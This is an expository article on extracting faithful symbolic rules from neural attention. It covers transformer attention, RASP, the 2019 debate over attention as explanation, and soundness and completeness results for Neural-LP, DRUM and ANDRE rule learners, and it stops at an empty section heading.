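# Extracting Faithful Symbolic Rules from Neural Network Attention through Discretisation

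## Attention, symbols and what it means for a rule to be faithful

Attention is an operation in neural networks that lets each part of an input draw information from the other parts, in proportions the network computes for each input. It is the central operation of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Anyone with access to the network can print these proportions, and they often look meaningful. For example, a verb may draw mostly on its object, and a pronoun on the noun it stands for. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to turn the proportions into rules, relations or short programs that a person can read and run.

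Attention is graded, so converting it into a discrete rule loses information. A position may take 40 per cent of its information from one place, 35 from another and 25 from a third, while the rule can include only some of these places. The resulting rule can seem right, and even solve the task, without describing what the network computes. Researchers call a rule *faithful* when it does describe that computation. They have several ways of testing for faithfulness, which do not always give the same result.

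### What an attention head computes

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, single letters or brackets. For each position in the sequence it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its place. An attention head multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To find how much position 5 should draw on position 2, the head multiplies the query from 5 and the key from 2 entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is a score, which tends to be high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The value from 2 is the content that position 5 draws on.

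Scores can have any size and either sign, so the head passes them through a function called softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. What comes out is a set of positive weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. In the notation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, the whole operation is

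$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in each key. The division keeps scores from growing with *d<sub>k</sub>*, because training can hardly adjust softmax's output when scores are very large.

Suppose a head attends to three positions, with scores of 0.47, 0.34 and 0 after the division. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Real values are vectors, but if we use the single numbers 0, 1 and 1 for simplicity, the output is 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.60.

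Attention of this sort is soft, meaning that every position gets some weight. Hard attention selects one position, or a tied set of positions, and ignores the rest. Scaling up the scores brings soft attention closer to hard attention. Multiplying the three scores by ten gives weights of roughly 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, and multiplying them by a hundred gives the first position almost all the weight. A network that has learned widely separated scores therefore behaves almost as if its attention were hard, which makes it a much better candidate for translation into rules than one whose weights stay close together.

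Each transformer layer runs several heads in parallel. The original transformer used eight heads per layer and a stack of six layers to read the input. After the heads, a small network processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. The heads and this network add their outputs to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. The vector is therefore a running sum that every layer adds to, called the residual stream. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors to keep their values in range. In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

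This adding-up makes attention weights hard to interpret. After a few layers, the state at the position of the word "bank" contains whatever earlier heads have added there, so a large weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean a large weight on the word itself.

### Ways of making attention discrete

The crudest method gives all the weight to the position with the largest share. Another sets a threshold and weights every position above it equally. Both can change what the network does. In the three-position head, suppose that a later component returns "yes" whenever the head's output is above 0.5. With soft attention the output is 0.60, so the result is yes. Taking the largest weight leaves only the first position, whose value is 0, so the result becomes no. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first two positions, whose plain average is exactly 0.5, so the result is also no.

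Discretisation changed the answer because two positions with the same value together held most of the weight, but neither held the largest share. There is also no natural place to put the threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would have kept all three positions, giving an average of 0.67 and preserving the answer. If the original weights had been 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, keeping only the largest would have introduced very little error, and one can prove a bound on that error under suitable conditions on the gap between scores.

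Clustering discretises the queries and keys instead of the attention weights. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences, sorted the queries and the keys separately into groups of similar vectors, and replaced each vector with the centre of its group before computing attention. The weights remain graded, but a head with ten groups of queries and ten groups of keys, for example, reduces to a table of a hundred scores that a person can read through one by one. Unlike a rule that takes the largest weight, this method depends on the inputs used to form the groups.

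All of this operates on a network already trained in the ordinary way. The alternative is to train a network so that its choices end up discrete. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) do this in *Learning Transformer Programs* with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. During training, the network samples from a probability distribution over the possible discrete choices, but the samples are softened to allow gradual adjustment. A setting called the temperature controls the softening, and the researchers lower it as training proceeds until the samples are practically all-or-nothing. They then fix the most probable choices and convert the network into a Python program that computes the same function.

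Extracting rules from an ordinary network leaves doubt about whether they match the network people use. A network designed to convert exactly into a program removes that doubt, but the design constraints may reduce accuracy or leave a program too long for anyone to follow. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. They counted 79 that extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 71 that inject it during training and 123 that build the two together, with a marked shift towards these hybrids after 2020. They also found that the studies evaluate their explanations very unevenly, so a claim of readability by design deserves the same testing as any other. Attention once had a reputation for being readable by nature.

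### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

To write down what a transformer does as a program, one needs a language with the right operations in it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. This short program counts how often each token occurs in its input:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
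count = selector_width(same_token);
count("hello");
```

The first line compares every pair of positions, including each position with itself, and marks the pairs that hold the same token. In "hello", each letter matches itself, and the two l's also match each other. The second line counts the matches for each position, and the third runs the program on "hello", which returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The other basic operation, *aggregate*, takes a set of marked pairs and, for each position, averages the values at the positions it is paired with. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a position is paired with the first two, the result at that position is 15. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to an attention head. Operations on one position at a time, such as adding two numbers or testing whether one exceeds the other, correspond to the per-position network, and the program's variables correspond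 roughly to the running state. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) uses this mapping to compile RASP programs into actual transformers.

An attention head can only average values, but that average can encode a count if the input starts with a marker token. Each position attends equally to the marker and to its matches. The marker has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, so a position with one match receives an average of 1/2 and a position with two matches receives 1/3. The per-position network can then recover the count from the fraction. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason trained transformers so often attend to separator tokens.

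RASP also has the transformer's limits. It has no loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A selection can depend only on the two positions it compares. RASP is stricter than the network in that a pair of positions is either marked or not, and all marked positions count equally. Later dialects differ on this point. C-RASP programs produce only counts and true-or-false values, while D-RASP, from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), keeps the softmax and therefore its graded weights.

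### Testing whether a rule fits the network

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and it can have either quality without the other. They concluded that a test of faithfulness should not use human opinion of the explanation, since anyone able to judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model. The test should also ignore whether answers to the task are correct, because a faithful account of a model that makes mistakes has to reproduce them. They thought hardly any method would achieve strict faithfulness. Explanations simplify, so they will be wrong somewhere, and it is more useful to ask how often and on which inputs.

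The simplest test is to run the extracted rules and the network on a sample of inputs and measure how often they agree, which Huang and colleagues call match accuracy. They count an input as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position the network was trained on. They accept a program as faithful when it matches on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This threshold is a convention, and a program could meet it while failing on the most unusual tenth of inputs.

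Agreement on a sample also gives little evidence about inputs unlike those in it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found that simplified copies of a network agreed closely with the original on familiar kinds of input but diverged from it on new ones. A stronger requirement is agreement on all inputs, which can be established only by a proof or by checking every input when there are few enough. Logicians divide this requirement into soundness (the rules conclude nothing that the network does not) and completeness (the rules reach every conclusion that the network does).

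Even if a set of rules matches all of a network's outputs, the network may compute them differently. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that sorts letters into alphabetical order and calculated that it would fit into a transformer with two layers of one head each. Networks of that size learned to sort with an average accuracy of 99.8 per cent, which is consistent with the program describing how they work. However, networks with only one layer, too few for the program as written, still reached 99.0 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when they had twice as many heads and wider vectors. These one-layer networks spread their attention almost evenly over the input. They had apparently learned to count how often each letter of a small alphabet occurred and to work out from the counts which letter belonged at each place.

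So the program sorts correctly, but not in the way these networks do. Comparing outputs would not have revealed this, because the networks also sort correctly. The written program works for an alphabet of any size, whereas the learned method depends on the alphabet being small. Weiss and colleagues compared programs and trained networks on eight tasks, and the best networks scored between 96 and 100 per cent on all of them. The learned attention fully matched the program's on only one task, counting tokens with a marker at the start, and partly matched it on reversing a sequence.

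One response is to compare the attention patterns themselves. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, score the overlap between a head's weights and those that a program predicts. They add up the smaller of the two weights at each pair of positions and divide by the sum of the larger ones, so identical patterns score 1. Other researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and at most about 0.69.

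However, similar patterns do not guarantee similar behaviour. In the three-position example, the version that keeps only the largest weight has an overlap of 0.25 with the original, and the version with the 0.3 threshold has an overlap of 0.60. Both change the answer from yes to no. A pattern that ignored the first position and split its weight equally between the other two would have an overlap of only 0.43, but its output of 1 would keep the answer at yes. The effect of an error depends on how sensitive the rest of the network is to it, which cannot be determined from the attention weights alone.

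Researchers can test whether a rule is faithful by intervening on the network while it runs. Hayes and colleagues replace a head's weights with the ones their program computes, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how much its performance drops. In a related method, researchers record a component's internal state on one input and insert it while the network processes another, to see whether the output changes as their account of the component predicts. This is called activation patching or an interchange intervention; *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the terms as synonyms.

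### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers came to prefer interventions as evidence partly because of an argument about whether attention weights explain anything. By 2019 it was common to colour the words of a text by their attention weights and present the picture as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on tasks such as judging film reviews, answering questions and recognising diagnoses in hospital notes. They mainly used recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and then apply attention to the results.

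Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is missing. The agreement was weak on film reviews, where the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input) was about 0.37, with 1 meaning identical rankings. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that handled each word separately before attention, which fits the suspicion that mixing between positions contributes to the weak agreement.

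They also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A deliberate search then found weights that emphasised "was" instead without changing the prediction. The search found such alternatives for a large share of inputs, but not all. When a network identified diabetes from a patient's notes, its decision depended on a few indicative words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

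Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from substituted attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. Because reviews in that dataset average 179 words and the network reduces each review to one number, many sets of weights give the same result. Showing that a rival explanation was a serious one would have to involve producing a network that computes those weights itself.

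"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One froze attention at equal weights for all words, and on some datasets the network did about as well as before (a score of 0.960 against 0.964 on classifying news articles). Such datasets cannot be used to test claims about attention, since the task does not need it. Another retrained the same network from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. A third gave the network's attention weights to a much simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights, so the network's weights did carry information about the words.

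In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a full rival network to match the original's predictions across the whole dataset while attending to different words. On film reviews, a rival predicted as well as the original with clearly different attention, though the difference was less extreme than what Jain and Wallace had obtained text by text. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the attention further from the original's and gave the resulting weights to the simple model, its score dropped to 0.700. They argued that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only one, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. They conceded that anyone who wanted a single faithful account had reason to hesitate.

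Neither side settled the matter, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no decisive theoretical support for either. Jain and Wallace's result is the more damaging one for rule extraction, and the rival networks confirmed a weaker form of it. If a network can make the same predictions with different attention, a rule that perfectly captures its attention may capture something the predictions don't depend on.

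Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers then moved from looking at weights to changing components and measuring the effect. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the argument that causal intervention is necessary, but Wiegreffe and Pinter argued only that a test has to take the whole model into account. Interventions were part of the dispute from early on. In the same year as Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper, Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same, as the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts. Others later switched off whole heads. In BERT, a transformer with 144 heads, most contributed little when researchers removed them one at a time. Such results need care because two heads may do the same job, so removing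 either one has little effect but removing both has a large one.

Hayes and colleagues write that replacing a head with a program sidesteps the old debate, because they judge the program by its consequences, not by whether it resembles an explanation. That is largely right, but in 2019 Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the attention weights at random without disturbing the prediction, and almost any program could replace a head like that and pass. A successful replacement is therefore evidence for a particular program only if a wrong program in the same place, or no head at all, does worse.

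## Logical rules read from attention over knowledge-graph relations

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which a relation links two things, such as *brother(Carl, Beth)* for "Carl is a brother of Beth". Such collections have gaps, and rules can fill some of them. If Carl is Beth's brother and Beth is Ann's parent, Carl must be Ann's uncle:

```
uncle(x, y) ← brother(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y)
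```

The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and the letters can stand for anyone. The conclusion on the left is the rule's head, and the conditions on the right are its body. This is a chain rule because each condition after the first starts from the person the previous one ended with. A finite set of if-then rules like this is a program in Datalog, a language that applies rules to a set of facts repeatedly until nothing new follows.

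Experts can write Datalog rules by hand, but slowly. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) presents Neural-LP, a network that learns them through attention. At each step, the network divides its attention among all the relations in the graph, such as *parent* and *brother*, instead of among positions in a text. Because relations have names, the weights look easy to read as a rule. The model is also simple enough for logicians to prove when such a reading is faithful and when it cannot be.

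### How Neural-LP follows chains of relations

Neural-LP stores each relation as a square table of zeros and ones, called an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every person. The matrix for *brother* has a 1 in Carl's row and Beth's column. Neural-LP represents each person as a vector with a single 1. Multiplying the *parent* matrix by Ann's vector gives a vector with a 1 for each of her parents, and multiplying the *brother* matrix by that result marks her parents' brothers. The entries count paths, so a person connected to Ann by two such paths would get a 2.

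A hand-written rule fixes which matrices to multiply. Neural-LP has to learn this, so at each step it multiplies by a weighted mixture of all of them. For chains of two steps, the scores of all possible answers are

$$\mathbf{s}=\Big(\sum_k a_{2,k}\,\mathbf{M}_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_{1,k}\,\mathbf{M}_k\Big)\mathbf{v}$$

where **v** is Ann's vector, **M**<sub>k</sub> is the matrix of relation *k*, and *a*<sub>t,k</sub> is the softmax weight of that relation at step *t*.

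Rules differ in length, so the model also stores the result of every step in a memory. Each new step starts from a weighted average of the earlier results, and the final score is a weighted average of them all, with softmax again supplying the weights. A recurrent network produces both sets of weights for each relation to be predicted, and training adjusts it to raise the scores of correct answers. No weight is tied to a particular person, so the trained model also works on people who were not in the training data. On a dataset of kinship terms from an Aboriginal Australian community, Neural-LP ranked the right answer in its top ten 90.2 per cent of the time. An earlier rule learner, which alternated between changing its rules and adjusting their confidences, did so 59.2 per cent of the time.

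Reading rules off the model amounts to multiplying out the brackets. Suppose that, for *uncle*, the first step gives *parent* a weight of 0.8 and *brother* 0.2, the second gives *brother* 0.7 and *parent* 0.3, and the memory simply passes each result to the next step. Four chains come out:

| Chain | Confidence |
|---|---|
| brother of a parent | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| parent of a parent | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
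| brother of a brother | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| parent of a brother | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues' extraction algorithm does the same for chains of any length up to the model's maximum. It starts from an empty rule with a confidence of 1. At every step, it extends the rule with every relation and multiplies the confidence by the memory weight and the relation weight. The user keeps the rules with confidence above a chosen threshold. Here a threshold of 0.3 leaves only the correct rule.

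Yang and colleagues kept softmax when running the model instead of selecting only the largest weight. They treated the weights as degrees of confidence in many rules at once, rather than as an approximation of a single choice. The model therefore still uses all four chains after the reader has discarded three.

### What soundness and completeness require

Yang and colleagues did not examine how closely the extracted rules matched the model's predictions. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, turned this into a question with a provable answer. Let *D* be any set of facts. Write *T*<sub>M</sub>(*D*) for the facts that model *M* predicts from *D*, meaning those that score above a classification threshold β. Write *T*<sub>R</sub>(*D*) for the facts that the rules *R* derive from *D* in one round. Then

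- *R* is sound for *M* if *T*<sub>R</sub>(*D*) ⊆ *T*<sub>M</sub>(*D*) for every *D*;
- *R* is complete for *M* if *T*<sub>M</sub>(*D*) ⊆ *T*<sub>R</sub>(*D*) for every *D*;
- *R* is faithful to *M* if it is both.

These definitions cover every possible set of facts, including those unlike the training data. They are as strict as the standard that Jacovi and Goldberg thought hardly any method would meet, but they concern only the model's outputs.

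The extracted rules are guaranteed to be sound if the extraction threshold, γ, is at least as high as β. The model's score for a fact is a sum with one term for each way that a chain matches the data, and no term is negative because softmax never produces a negative weight. If a rule with a confidence above β applies, its term alone therefore pushes the score above β. A γ lower than β removes this guarantee. For example, a model with β at 0.5 rejects a fact that scores exactly 0.5, but a γ of 0.4 would admit the rule that derives it.

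The extracted rules can still be incomplete. Suppose that both thresholds of the *uncle* model are 0.3 and that Dan has four brothers. Each of them is also a brother of the other three, so the chain *brother of a brother* links him to Dan in three ways. The chain has a confidence of only 0.14, but three matches bring the score to 0.42, and the model concludes that all of Dan's brothers are his uncles. The only extracted rule is the sensible *brother of a parent*, which does not account for this error.

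### A model that no Datalog program can match

Tena Cucala and colleagues constructed a Neural-LP model that no Datalog program matches, which shows that a better extraction algorithm would not always help. The model predicts *connected(x, z)* from chains of two *link* facts. Each matching chain contributes 0.5 and the classification threshold is 0.75, so one chain is not enough.

The first dataset contains *link(a, b)* and *link(b, d)*. One path leads from *a* to *d*, so *connected(a, d)* scores 0.5 and the model rejects it. The second dataset adds *link(a, c)* and *link(c, d)*, which form a second path, so the score rises to 1.0 and the model accepts it.

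If some Datalog program agreed with the model on every dataset, it would derive *connected(a, d)* from the second dataset. We can choose *c* to be a name that does not appear in the program, then rename it to *b* throughout that dataset. The four facts then become the two facts of the first dataset. Plain Datalog cannot require two variables to stand for different things, so every rule that applied before the renaming still applies. The program would therefore also derive *connected(a, d)* from the first dataset, where the model rejects it, so no Datalog program can agree with the model on every dataset.

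The model counts how many times a rule's body matches the data, while a Datalog rule only checks whether it matches at all. The proof uses some weights of exactly 0 and 1, which softmax approaches but never reaches. This hardly weakens the proof, since small changes to the weights would still leave one path well below 0.75 and two paths well above it.

Besides counting, extraction misses the effect of adding confidences together. Two different chains with confidences of 0.2 each can together raise a fact's score above a threshold of 0.3. Datalog could express this with one rule whose body contains both chains, but Neural-LP's algorithm only produces rules with a single chain. The model can also reach the same chain by several routes through its memory. It adds up the routes' confidences, whereas the algorithm compares each one with the threshold separately.

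Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237 (general facts about the world), NELL-995 (facts a program gathered from the web) and WN18RR (relations between word senses). They set the extraction threshold equal to the classification threshold, which gives the largest set of rules certain to be sound, and measured what share of the model's predicted facts the rules could derive.

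On the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 benchmarks, the rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the predicted facts. On WN18RR they typically derived between 5 and 30 per cent. At a threshold of 0.001, the lowest tried, coverage ranged from about 1 per cent on the worst benchmark to 54 per cent on the best, and at 0.5 it was zero on all 12 benchmarks.

These models used chains of up to three steps, and the confidence of a rule in such a model is the product of seven weights. Seven weights of 0.5 multiply to about 0.008, so a threshold of 0.01 excludes even a chain that the model favours quite strongly at every step. The sum over many weak chains and many matches still exceeds the threshold. The extracted rules are therefore all true of the model, but they do not explain most of its predictions. Part of this gap comes from counting, and no Datalog program could close that part. A better algorithm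 might recover the rest, but the experiment does not measure the two parts separately.

### Replacing sums with maxima

Tena Cucala and colleagues' remedy was to change the model. Their max-Neural-LP takes the largest value wherever Neural-LP adds several together. This includes the additions inside matrix multiplication, where the usual sum of products becomes

$$(\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{B})_{ij}=\max_k\; a_{ik}\,b_{kj}$$

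A fact's score is then its single largest term. In the counterexample, *connected(a, d)* scores 0.5 in both datasets, so the model rejects it in both. Dan's brothers score 0.14 no matter how many there are.

The original extraction algorithm is now faithful when γ equals β. If the model predicts a fact, the fact's score exceeds β. That score is the confidence of one chain, multiplied by 1 if every fact along the path is in the data and by 0 otherwise. Since β is not negative, every fact along the path must be in the data, and the chain's confidence must exceed β. The algorithm has therefore extracted that chain as a rule, and the rule derives the predicted fact. Soundness follows as before.

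The model loses the ability to add evidence together, much as a transformer does when its attention selects only one position. This loss did little harm on these benchmarks. Max-Neural-LP had the higher F1, the standard summary score, on 11 of the 12. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true facts found. Most differences were small, such as 23.5 against 23.1 on one FB15K-237 set, though on one NELL-995 set the score rose from 12.3 to 60.7.

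The results on WN18RR are worse. On two of those sets, the share of test facts that the model classified correctly fell from 48.4 to 26.8 per cent and from 46.0 to 17.0 per cent. Half the test facts were true and half false, so random guessing would have done better than either model, and rules faithful to these models would reproduce their errors.

The extracted program may also contain too many rules for a person to read, even though it describes the model exactly. The best classification threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001. The confidences for one head relation add up to 1, so as many as 100,000 chains could exceed that threshold.

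### DRUM and the price of keeping the count

Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, had earlier found a different fault in Neural-LP, which is that learning some correct rules makes it give confidence to incorrect ones too. For example, an uncle can be a parent's brother or an aunt's husband. To learn both rules, the model needs weight on *parent* and *aunt* at one step and on *brother* and *husband* at the other. If it splits the weight equally at each step, all four combinations get a confidence of 0.25, including "husband of a parent", who is usually the father.

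They proved a general form of this for rules of the maximum length. Any two such rules are linked by a series of others, each differing from the next in one condition, and every rule in the series has at least as high a confidence as the lower-confidence rule of the two. A wrong rule can therefore rank highly just because it shares a condition with a correct one.

DRUM avoids the problem by running several sets of weights in parallel and adding their outputs, so one set can represent the first rule and another the second. It also includes an identity relation, which links every entity to itself, so a chain can use a step while staying at the same entity. This lets DRUM learn short rules without Neural-LP's memory.

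On FB15K-237, DRUM's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's list) was 0.343, against 0.24 for Neural-LP. Much of that gain came from longer rules. With chains limited to two steps, as they were for Neural-LP, DRUM reached only 0.250.

DRUM's rules also looked better than Neural-LP's. Two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced which list, read down the rules for three family relations until they reached one that seemed wrong. For *sister*, they accepted the first ten of DRUM's rules and the first three of Neural-LP's. For *father* they accepted five and two, and for *uncle* six each. But the students were judging whether the rules are true of families, not whether they describe the model. One of Neural-LP's top three rules for *son*, that anyone's brother is their son, is false but may still accurately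 reflect where the model had put its weight.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) applied the formal definitions to DRUM and found that its predictions can also depend on counting. In one example, a model diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. As with Neural-LP, a high enough extraction threshold guarantees soundness, and for some models no Datalog program is faithful. In the experiments, the usual chain rules derived less than 7 per cent of DRUM's predictions at every threshold tried.

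Instead of taking the counting out of the model, Wang and colleagues first added it to the rules, by allowing a rule to state that two variables stand for different things. The flu model then has an exact translation, in which *p*, *q* and *r* are people and *d* is a disease:

```
has(p, d) ← met(p, q) ∧ has(q, d)
          ∧ met(p, r) ∧ has(r, d)
          ∧ q ≠ r
```

This rule, called a multipath rule, requires two separate paths from the patient to the disease and assumes that different names refer to different people. The renaming argument no longer works against such rules, because merging two people violates the inequality between them.

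A model might add up any number of matches, but no rule needs more than a fixed number of paths. If each match of a chain contributes a weight *w*, then ⌊β/*w*⌋ + 1 matches are enough on their own to cross the threshold β, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With a threshold of 0.75 and a weight of 0.5, two matches are enough, so a rule needs at most two copies of the path.

The resulting program is faithful to any DRUM model, but finding it means considering every combination of chains and counts that could together reach the threshold. Ten relations, each usable in both directions, give 420 chains of one or two steps. Even if each chain could only be present or absent, every head relation would have 2<sup>420</sup> combinations to consider. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical and that rules with so many conditions are hard to interpret.

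They offered two solutions. The first covers only a single dataset. For each fact that the model predicts on that dataset, an algorithm finds the paths behind the prediction and writes a multipath rule. These rules are sound on all data and complete on that dataset, and computing them took less than three minutes on every benchmark. They suit a knowledge graph that seldom changes, because new data may require new rules.

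The other way is to restrict the model, as max-Neural-LP does. MMDRUM uses maxima throughout, so plain chain rules describe it faithfully and an algorithm can list them efficiently. It can no longer learn a rule that needs two separate connections between the same pair, such as one that infers citizenship from being born in a country *and* living there. SMDRUM takes maxima within each set of weights but still adds the sets together. It can therefore learn the citizenship rule, though it cannot count matches, and extracting its full program can still take exponential time. Wang and colleagues compared the F1 scores of all four models, with rules of at most two steps:

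| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM | Neural-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 (four sets) | 45.9–58.7 | 46.0–56.6 | 46.0–57.1 | 42.6–56.8 |
| NELL-995, first set | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 | 23.0 |
| NELL-995, other three sets | 69.5–71.6 | 69.1–71.6 | 69.2–71.6 | 68.9–69.1 |
| WN18RR (four sets) | 43.4–75.6 | 37.3–71.0 | 33.1–68.4 | 16.2–33.5 |
| Family relations | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

How much the score drops when the program is made readable and faithful depends on the data. The drop is close to zero on FB15K-237 and most of the NELL-995 sets, but each restriction lowered the score on every WN18RR set. On the first NELL-995 set, MMDRUM lost most of DRUM's performance while SMDRUM lost little, which suggests that combining the sets of weights mattered more there than counting did.

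The order is reversed on family relations, and the extracted rules suggest why. MMDRUM's best rules are obviously correct, such as "a daughter of someone's brother is their niece". Many of SMDRUM's extra rules add an irrelevant second path to a chain that was already sufficient, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

### Why the proofs need non-negative weights

All these results rely on scores that never fall when facts are added. Datalog has the same property, since a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Neural-LP and DRUM have it automatically because they use softmax, but many other networks lack it.

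Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, studied a popular kind of network in which each node of the graph adds up information from its neighbours. It uses no attention, and its weights can be negative, so enough additional facts can lower a score and withdraw a prediction. They verified that no Datalog rule was sound for the models they trained in the ordinary way, even when the models had near-perfect accuracy and simple Datalog rules had generated the missing facts. Setting near-zero weights to exactly zero during training produced some sound rules, but accuracy fell further as they removed more weights.

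Forcing the scores never to fall may reduce performance less than that suggests. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) reports that graph networks under this constraint performed either slightly worse than unrestricted ones or better, and yielded many sound rules with inequalities. A transformer's attention weights are never negative either, but the values they multiply can be, so the soundness argument for Neural-LP does not carry over to language models.

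### ANDRE and extraction without a guarantee

Other recent rule learners still rely on heuristics to extract rules. For each condition, *GLIDR* (2025) keeps the relations that together hold a chosen share of the probability and joins them with "or" if there are several. In its tests, no single heuristic worked best for all rules.

Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, use attention for a new purpose, as a soft version of the logical words "and" and "or". Their system takes in truth values between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for a fact that is probably true. Many earlier systems computed "and" by multiplying such values, which makes long rules fade. Ten conditions at 0.9 multiply to about 0.35, although each is nearly certain. ANDRE takes a weighted average that strongly favours the smallest value:

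$$\mathrm{and}(b_1,\dots,b_m)=\sum_{j}\frac{e^{-\beta b_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta b_k}}\;b_j$$

Here β is a sharpness setting, normally 20, rather than a classification threshold. Ten conditions at 0.9 now give 0.9, and conditions at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give almost exactly 0.3. Changing the sign of the exponents makes the operator favour the largest value instead, so it serves as "or". Replacing these operators with multiplication-based ones lowered average accuracy on synthetic data from 0.92 to 0.76.

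For each candidate condition in a rule, the network learns the probabilities of using the condition, using its negation, and leaving it out. To extract a rule, ANDRE computes the entropy of these three probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the entropy is below a cut-off, ANDRE applies the most probable option. Otherwise, it drops the condition. The cut-off is 0.4 for clean data and 0.8 for noisy data. If the three probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, their entropy is about 0.69, so ANDRE would keep the condition at the 0.8 cut-off but drop it at 0.4, even though the trained network is the same. Sharifi and colleagues list this sensitivity in borderline cases among the system's limitations.

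The researchers tested the rules against data and known answers. ANDRE's rules were fully accurate on ten standard tasks, such as defining *grandparent* or *even number*, while Neural-LP's were fully accurate on three. When the researchers generated data from a known rule and corrupted between 5 and 45 per cent of the labels, ANDRE recovered the rule in 9 of 14 settings, and a rival system, DFORL, recovered it in one. These are good results for a system meant to discover true rules, but they do not measure how often the rules agree with the network. A network trained on corrupted labels could well have learned something besides the rule extracted from it.

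ANDRE's proofs show that for any given truth values, some sharpness setting brings soft "and" closer to the true minimum than multiplication does, and likewise for "or" and the maximum. The setting can differ between inputs, so the proofs do not cover a fixed value of 20. The proof for "or" also wrongly treats the multiplication-based formula as falling below the maximum, which it never does (0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8), but the conclusion still holds once this is corrected. The proofs do not relate the extracted rules to the trained network, so ANDRE guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

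A rule can also have high accuracy without ever applying. In a medical knowledge base, ANDRE extracted five different rules for when one thing *interacts with* another. One combines *treats* with *developmental form of*, and another combines *ingredient of* with *interconnects*. All five have the same accuracy, 87.22 per cent on the training data and 87.44 per cent on held-out data. Most likely, none of them ever applies, and the figures are just the share of pairs that do not interact.

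## Transformers trained to turn into readable programs

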